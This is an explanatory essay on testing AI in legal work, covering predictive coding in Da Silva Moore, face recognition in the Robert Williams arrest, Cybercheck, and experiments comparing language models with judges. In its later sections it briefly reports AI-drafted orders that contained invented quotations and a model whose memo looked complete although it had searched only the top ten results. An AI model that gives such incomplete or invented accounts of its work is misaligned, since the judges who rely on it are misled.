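In 2012, Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, wrote what appears to be the first court opinion to approve computer-assisted review. Five women had sued the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary MSL for sex discrimination, and MSL had about three million electronic documents to search. The sides agreed that MSL could use the software but disagreed about how.

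In *Selected Court Citations*, Grossman and Cormack reproduce the passage in which Peck cites their study. The passage sets the goal as higher recall and precision than another method would achieve, at a cost proportionate to the value of the case. So the research helped the judge define a good review, but MSL still had to show that its own review was good.

The procedure that Peck (2012), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, accepted had several checks:

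1. Senior lawyers would read a random sample of 2,399 documents, along with others found by keyword and by judgement, to train the software.
2. MSL would correct the software over seven rounds, reading at least 500 documents each time.
3. MSL would then read another random 2,399 from the documents that the software had rejected, to see whether it had missed anything important.
4. The women's lawyers would see every document used in these steps, including the irrelevant ones, unless it was privileged.

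Peck was prepared to order more rounds if the software was still producing odd results after seven. He refused MSL's request to hand over only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, which MSL expected to cost $200,000 to review and produce. He called the proposal a "pig in a poke", since nobody could know whether 40,000 was a sensible place to stop until they had seen the results.

The plaintiffs' technical adviser made much the same distinction between general and local evidence. He agreed that such software usually works better than the alternatives, but had not yet agreed that it would work in this case. The plaintiffs objected to the whole procedure, but a district judge upheld it in April 2012, according to *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding*.

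Peck also thought that *Daubert* would not apply, because document review finds evidence and the jury never has to accept the software's opinion of it. If someone challenged a review, he cared more about what the lawyers had done and whether the review had found most of the relevant documents than about the science inside the vendor's "black box".

The sample of 2,399 is less precise than it sounds. It is large enough to estimate what share of three million documents is relevant to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. But two points of three million is 60,000 documents. Suppose, in an invented example, that the software finds 40,000 relevant documents and rejects 2.9 million, and that 12 of the 2,399 in the final sample turn out to be relevant:

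missed documents = 2,900,000 × (12 ÷ 2,399) ≈ 14,500

recall = 40,000 ÷ (40,000 + 14,500) ≈ 73%

Because the estimate rests on only 12 documents, the true recall could be anywhere from about 61% to 84%. The organisers of TREC saw this weakness too. In their report on the 2011 tests, quoted in ArnoldIT's *The TREC 2011 Results and Predictive Whatevers* (2012), they asked for better ways to estimate recall during a review, so that lawyers could reasonably decide that "enough is enough". Still, the sample could have revealed a disastrous search, and the other side could look at the missed documents and argue about their importance.

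### Review by large language models

Lawyers can now have a large language model read each document and decide whether it is relevant. The scores of H5 and Waterloo are not evidence that this works, because those teams used different methods with a great deal of human correction. *Da Silva Moore* is a better guide, because Peck approved a procedure with quality checks and did not endorse any vendor or product. Reviewing a random sample of rejected documents tests a language model as well as it tests older software.

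Lawyers remain responsible for discovery when they use software. Under the federal discovery rules, an attorney must certify responses after a reasonable inquiry, and may have to defend how the search was done. A firm using a language model should therefore keep a record of the instructions and model version it used, and draw a new sample if either changes during the review.

### Face recognition

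Face recognition has had better independent testing than most AI, because NIST runs the evaluations on its own private data. In the tests closest to police work, the software searches a large collection of photos for one person's face. NIST measures how often the software misses a person who is in the collection and how often it returns a match when the person isn't in it. Companies advertise the results. Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police, has cited NIST tests to support its claim of accuracy above 99%.

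Those tests are good evidence about the software, but an investigation has other weak points. The size of the search matters, for a start:

expected false matches = false match rate × number of photographs searched

If software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, and police search 10 million licence photographs for a thief who isn't among them, they should expect about 10 false matches. Error rates can also differ between groups. In 2019 NIST reported that, in comparisons of two photographs, many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Black and Asian faces than for white ones, although the differences were much smaller for some of the most accurate algorithms.

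In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Face recognition software had linked a poor-quality image from the shop's camera to his old driving licence photograph. Police then put his picture in a photo line-up for a security contractor, who picked him out despite having seen the thief only on video. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody for a crime he had nothing to do with, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

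A high score on clear photographs is weak evidence that a search with an image like that will be accurate. The line-up wasn't independent of the search, although it looked like a second check. When software that searches for similar faces is wrong, it tends to return an innocent person who resembles the thief, so a witness comparing faces is likely to make the same mistake.

Rules 702 and 707 would not have protected Williams, because they govern evidence in court and his case never reached trial. He sued, and Detroit agreed in a 2024 settlement that its police would not arrest anyone on a face recognition result alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. Officers must first find other evidence connecting the person to the crime.

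### Cybercheck and AI-text detection

Courts had far less to examine with Cybercheck. Its maker, the Canadian company Global Intelligence, said the software could use publicly available online data to place a suspect's device near a crime scene at a particular time. NBC News reported in 2024 that police had used it in thousands of cases and that the company's founder put its accuracy above 90%. Prosecutors had presented its findings in murder trials.

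An Ohio judge excluded a Cybercheck report after the founder refused to disclose how the software worked, NBC News reported, and a New York judge excluded its findings because prosecutors hadn't shown that the method was reliable or well accepted. An accuracy figure of 90% was of little use when defence lawyers could neither repeat the search nor see how anyone had established that earlier results were right. In the MSL dispute, where nobody's liberty was at stake, MSL's opponents had been able to inspect the documents used to train the software.

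Schools and universities face a similar problem when a detector reports that a student used AI to write an essay. The FTC's case against Workado showed that a detector advertised as 98% accurate could do much worse on a different kind of text. Testing the detector on essays by the institution's own students would be better, but the institution would need to know for certain who wrote them.

Records of how a student worked can be more useful than any detector. In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), a Massachusetts high school had punished a student for using AI in a history project, and his parents asked a federal court to order the school to change his grade and record while the case continued. The court refused. A detector had flagged the work, but teachers had also looked at the document's revision history. It showed large blocks of pasted text and less than an hour of work, while classmates had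 spent several hours. The project also cited books that didn't exist. The school could explain that evidence to the student and let him answer it, whatever the detector's error rate.

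## Deciding whether a model may make or draft a ruling

Courts also have to decide whether to use AI in their own work. People who think a model could judge disputes can cite some striking test results. In the best-known test, GPT-5 applied the law correctly every time, while federal judges did so about half the time.

### Two experiments with judges as the comparison

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, ran two experiments. In each, they gave a language model a case file that other researchers had already tested on federal judges.

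Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026, first posted in January 2025) used a war-crimes appeal. A trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding crimes in the former Yugoslavia, and the main issue on appeal was whether prosecutors had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards those crimes. Across four versions of the file, the defendant either worked for reconciliation after the war or mocked the tribunal, and an earlier ruling supported either upholding or overturning his conviction. Only the earlier ruling was supposed to matter legally.

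Thirty-one judges had each decided one of four versions of the case. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each version, for 100 decisions. The trial judgment and the earlier ruling were too long for the model, so it worked from its own summaries of them.

The earlier ruling had a clear effect on GPT-4o's decisions, but the defendant's character had no significant effect. The reverse was true for the judges. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the defendant was sympathetic but the earlier ruling supported his conviction. In that condition, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while the judges upheld it 40% of the time. Law students who had decided the same appeal behaved much more like GPT-4o than like the judges.

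The second experiment in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a more ordinary dispute. A passenger was badly hurt in a car accident, and her damages for pain and similar harm came to $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The only question was which state's law applied.

The answer depended on where the court was. A Wyoming court had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court had to work out which state had the "most significant relationship" to the dispute and use that state's law. The experiment's original designers took this to be the state where both people lived. The experiment varied the court, the place of the accident and which party was more sympathetic, making eight scenarios. GPT-5 decided each one 25 times.

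| Court | GPT-5 correct | Judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (fixed rule) | 100 of 100 | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| South Dakota (open standard) | 100 of 100 | 22 of 48 (46%) |
| Both | 200 of 200 | 32 of 61 (52%) |

Most of the judges received the South Dakota version, which pulled their overall score down to 52%. Posner and Saran doubt that this version has only one correct answer, because the standard lets a judge weigh several connections to each state. Wyoming's rule leaves much less room for argument, and the judges who received that version did far better. But there were only 13 of them, so their true rate of correct answers could be anywhere from about 46% to 95%.

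Some of the judges' departures, though, were mistakes rather than reasonable uses of discretion. Of the 26 South Dakota judges who gave the "wrong" answer, 14 looked at where the two people lived by the time of the lawsuit instead of at the time of the accident. The judges had 50 minutes and no law clerks, so they would probably make fewer such mistakes at work.

GPT-5's perfect score is also based on less evidence than it seems. Running one model 200 times is more like asking one person the same questions repeatedly than like asking 200 judges, and all eight scenarios came from one dispute. Even if the scenarios had been eight randomly chosen cases, eight correct answers would be compatible with an error rate of up to 31%. The facts in the file were also already settled, whereas a trial judge often has to decide which witness to believe.

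Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5, but GPT-4o scored 90% and GPT-4.1 only 50%. GPT-4.1 always chose the state where both people lived, so it was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming.

### Whether departing from a rule is an error

Posner and Saran don't conclude that GPT-5 is a better judge than the humans. Legal scholars distinguish formalists, who think judges should follow the rules, from realists, who stress that judges also consider morality and the consequences of a ruling. For a realist, a judge who bends a rule to avoid an unjust result may be doing the job properly, so following the rules perfectly could be a defect.

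For example, the judges applied the damages cap in 31% of cases, although the law required it in 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unfair to deny full compensation to a badly injured woman, but the sample is too small to be sure. The judges took the test in 2017 and 2018, and the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap as unconstitutional in 2019.

A realist could say that the judges had sensed a real injustice. A formalist could reply that the Kansas court dealt with it properly, by hearing arguments about the cap and ruling on it openly. Two of the Wyoming judges were also fairly open, since they cited a public policy exception to the rule. A judge who avoids the cap by quietly choosing the other state's law gives the losing side no chance to answer the real reason for the decision.

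Posner and Saran also argue that GPT-4o is probably a worse judge than the professionals because it decided the war-crimes appeal like a student, and few people would want students as judges. This argument is weaker, because students lack experience but could still be right about a particular point of law. The judges also upheld a sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when the earlier ruling favoured overturning it than when it favoured upholding it. That is hard to explain as wisdom, although with so few judges it could be chance.

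A larger study suggests that models have trouble balancing a rule against a fair result. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Its six experiments covered about 50,000 decisions in which the two could conflict.

People gave some weight to both the rules and fairness. Models told to follow the law largely ignored fairness, and those told to do justice disregarded the rules. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed little. Asking a model to predict what a judge would do made it somewhat less rigid, but it remained far more rigid than people.

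So the person who writes an AI judge's instructions may settle in one sentence a question that human judges weigh in each case. These three models are no longer current, and newer ones might weigh that question better. But a test that counts every departure from the rule as an error, as the choice-of-law experiment does, would give such a model a lower score.

Katz and Zamir also found that models' decisions vary much less than people's. That is mostly good, since a litigant's fate shouldn't depend on which judge is free. But when judges disagree, a higher court can compare their reasoning and correct it. If every court used the same model, they might all make the same mistake, with no disagreement to draw attention to it.

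### LegalBench and the contract professors

People also cite more general legal tests such as LegalBench, a large collection of legal reasoning tasks that include spotting a legal issue, recalling a rule and interpreting a clause. Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first in October with 88.56%, and the top ten models were less than two points apart.

One question asks where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers notice that a lawsuit has begun. A model that named Rule 5 as the main source and mentioned Rule 4 further down got no credit. This marking is reasonable for a quiz but has little to do with deciding who should win a lawsuit.

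The scores can also be a poor guide to how a model applies a rule. GPT-4.1 scores 83.1% on LegalBench, slightly more than GPT-4o. A court that used LegalBench to choose between them would have picked GPT-4.1, the one that never followed Wyoming's rule.

For the second result, 16 US law professors wrote and answered 40 questions of the kind contracts students ask. They then compared answers without knowing which came from a colleague and which from an AI model. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the professors preferred the AI answer in about 75% of 2,918 comparisons, and flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with 12% of their colleagues'. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, according to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*.

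This is strong evidence that models can explain contract law to students, which is what the study set out to test. A judge needs that knowledge too, but also has to weigh opposing briefs and disputed evidence and rule against one of the parties, none of which is involved in answering a student's question. Where courts disagree, a judge has to choose a position, while a good tutor can simply explain the disagreement.

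Nyarko and colleagues also say that an LLM judge can reliably extend their evaluation to more models. That may not hold for other legal writing. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), three models took the written exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o gave each of them 85 to 90 points, more than the human examiners did.

Models look much less capable in tests of complete pieces of legal work. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports results on a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, in which agents work with case files and produce legal documents. In November, the best agent met 96% of the individual requirements but met all of them on only 27% of tasks. Many of the missed requirements may be minor, and the graders were language models. But a single serious error, such as granting the wrong remedy, makes a draft order wrong even if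 it sets out the facts and the law correctly.

### Different wording and different models

Some legal questions depend on how an ordinary person would understand a word. Carissa Chen, a doctoral student at Harvard, put 100 such questions from past cases to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries. Harvard Law School reports that the answers changed over time and with irrelevant context. For example, telling a model that red is the best colour in the world affected its answer about whether a tomato is a vegetable.

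*Prompting from the bench* (2025) also reports unstable answers about ordinary meaning. But when Posner and Saran reworded their instructions in the choice-of-law experiment, GPT-5 still gave the expected answer every time. There the model had briefs, cases and a fairly definite rule to work from, while a bare question about a word's meaning gives it much less.

Chen suggests using this instability to find easy cases. If many models give the same answer however someone phrases the question, the meaning may be clear. This is a sensible first check, but models share many errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

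Models can also disagree when they all get the facts and the arithmetic right. Suppose a supplier has promised goods to one customer and then gets a much better offer from another. The supplier could break the first contract, compensate the first customer in full and still make more money. Some legal thinkers see nothing wrong with this, while others think that a contract is a promise and that compensation doesn't excuse breaking it.

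Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* summarises an experiment that put this choice to five leading models of 2025 and collected 158,388 decisions. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%. All the models correctly calculated the price at which breaking the contract would pay.

The models still disagreed when told to act as the client's lawyer. The instruction made Claude Opus 4.1 recommend a breach 24 percentage points more often and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21 points less often. It made no difference to GPT-5.

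Rizner works for Filevine, which sells legal software, and the experiment was about advice to clients, not rulings. Still, every model would have scored full marks on a test of the calculation, which would not have shown the 96-point difference in their advice. A court that uses a model where the law leaves room for judgment is also choosing that model's views, even if nobody there knows what they are.

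### What judges already do

*An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of 112 federal judges. More than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% used AI weekly or daily. About 20% formally prohibited AI in their chambers, 18% discouraged it, and nearly a quarter had no official policy. Even if the sample was random, the 60% could be off by about nine points either way.

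The best-known judge to use chatbots is Kevin Newsom, who sits on a federal appeals court. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the court had to consider whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Newsom couldn't settle the question with dictionaries, so he asked chatbots and described the results in a separate opinion. Their answers didn't affect the outcome. Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he compared several answers from several models to see what they had in common.

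Newsom was open about what he did and doesn't think judges should ask a chatbot to decide the case. But Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that an ordinary chat window is a bad tool even for his limited purpose, because it shows one answer and hides how much the answers vary. They also suspect that judges will turn to AI mainly in hard cases, where it is more likely to fail. Newsom, for example, had spent hours on the trampoline question before he tried it.

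Two federal judges acknowledged that people in their chambers had used AI to draft orders that turned out to contain invented material. According to Ho and Martin, one of these judges attributed made-up quotations to the defendants and indicated that motions to dismiss had failed when the court had granted them. Both kinds of error are easy to catch by checking the draft against the case file, but the judges' signatures did not guarantee that anyone had checked.

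A draft can also affect the decision in ways that a citation check won't reveal. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study of a Chinese court where judges decided the outcome and then asked a model to justify it. Judges traditionally test a decision by writing out the reasons for it, and they lose that test if a model will argue for whatever result it is given. If the model drafts first, the judge may become attached to its answer. A judge could instead write down a tentative result with the main reasons, and then ask the model for the best argument against it.

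Omissions are the hardest errors to spot. Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5 whether a federal agency had properly answered public objections when it withdrew some regulations. In 18 minutes, it searched a file of 88,800 comments and wrote a structured memo with citations. Ho and Martin had to examine its searches to find that it had retrieved only the top ten results for each one. A judge who read only the memo could easily have thought it was complete.

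The same article makes a good case for using AI in research. In 2010, Justice Stephen Breyer attached a 43-page list of federal offices to a dissent to show how far the Supreme Court's ruling might reach. A system from Ho's laboratory at Stanford found 93% of the offices on his list in under an hour, along with at least eight plausible ones that Breyer had missed. The Court later struck down the law protecting one of those eight.

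### The options for courts

Some chambers ban AI, which is a reasonable precaution for a court without secure software or training. Ho and Martin object that lawyers will use it anyway, and that judges who never try it will be worse at noticing its mistakes. A ban can also be hard to enforce, since ordinary search engines now give AI answers.

Other courts could let each judge decide. Judges would learn faster, but those with personal accounts would send their unfinished thinking to a technology company. That company might later be a party in their court, and it shouldn't be able to use a judge's old questions to plan its case.

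A third option is to buy AI from the legal publishers that judges already use. These products search large legal databases, but the hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in the earlier Stanford tests suggest a mixed record. Ho and Martin add that when researchers asked for a list of all federal crimes, Westlaw's tool found fewer than half as many as Google's general research agent and included 121 provisions that do not exist. In an informal comparison of ten states' open-meeting laws, Claude Fable 5 gave a better answer than Westlaw for at least seven states.

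They propose that the judiciary run its own test environment, where judges and staff could put the same question to several leading models. It would start with only public records. Contracts would forbid the AI companies from keeping the judges' questions or training on them, and the system would record which version of a model gave each answer. Stanford runs something similar for nearly 40,000 people, with one or two full-time engineers and model costs of tens of thousands of dollars a month.

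Ho has a stake in this, because his laboratory builds legal AI and he helped run the tests that the publishers disputed. But the proposal would let courts check his findings for themselves, and it doesn't commit them to using AI in real cases.

Judges would need to choose the tests carefully. Ho and Martin suggest comparing the models' answers with known outcomes, but agreement with an old ruling is good evidence only if the ruling was sound. Courts could get clearer results by changing an irrelevant detail, such as the order of the briefs, or by inserting a false statement about a precedent. When Ho and Martin inserted such a statement in a simulated oral argument, the model accepted it and reasoned from it.

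### Who may decide

Even a perfect score on these tests cannot give a model the authority to decide a case. Federal judges get theirs from the Constitution and statutes, which set out who appoints them, what they may decide and who can overturn them. Even a mediocre judge keeps that authority until removed by the proper process.

In February 2026, a federal appeals court commented on a trial judge who had told a newspaper about using AI in a case on Texas election law. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), the appeals court quoted a senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment". That objection applies regardless of how often the AI is right.

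Posner takes a similar view of very close cases. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said he wanted "a human to flip the coin" so that people could argue about the result. Such cases may have no correct answer to test a model against, so the choice of who decides matters most.

Accuracy counts for more in disputes where the rule is clear and the stakes are low. Posner and Saran can imagine AI deciding such disputes, subject to review by human judges. A legislature would have to authorise this, and a high score on a large sample of real disputes of that kind would be a good reason to do so.

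In private arbitration, the parties can give a decision-maker its authority by agreeing to use it. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI arbitration platform, and University of Chicago Law School says such systems could make decisions faster and much more cheaply. Neither benefit is evidence of accuracy, which matters even more in arbitration than in court because US courts rarely overturn an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong.

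Before agreeing to an AI arbitrator, a party should ask how many disputes of the same kind it has been tested on, and whether the people who judged its awards had first decided the cases independently. The party should also ask how often human reviewers change the arbitrator's awards, and whether its errors tend to favour one side, such as companies that use the service frequently.

The contract should also name the model. Rizner recommends that parties who expect AI to help decide a dispute consider naming one in advance, and *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) proposes similar clauses for using AI to work out what an incomplete contract means. Before a dispute starts, neither side knows which model's answer would help it, but afterward each can try several models and offer the answer it likes best.
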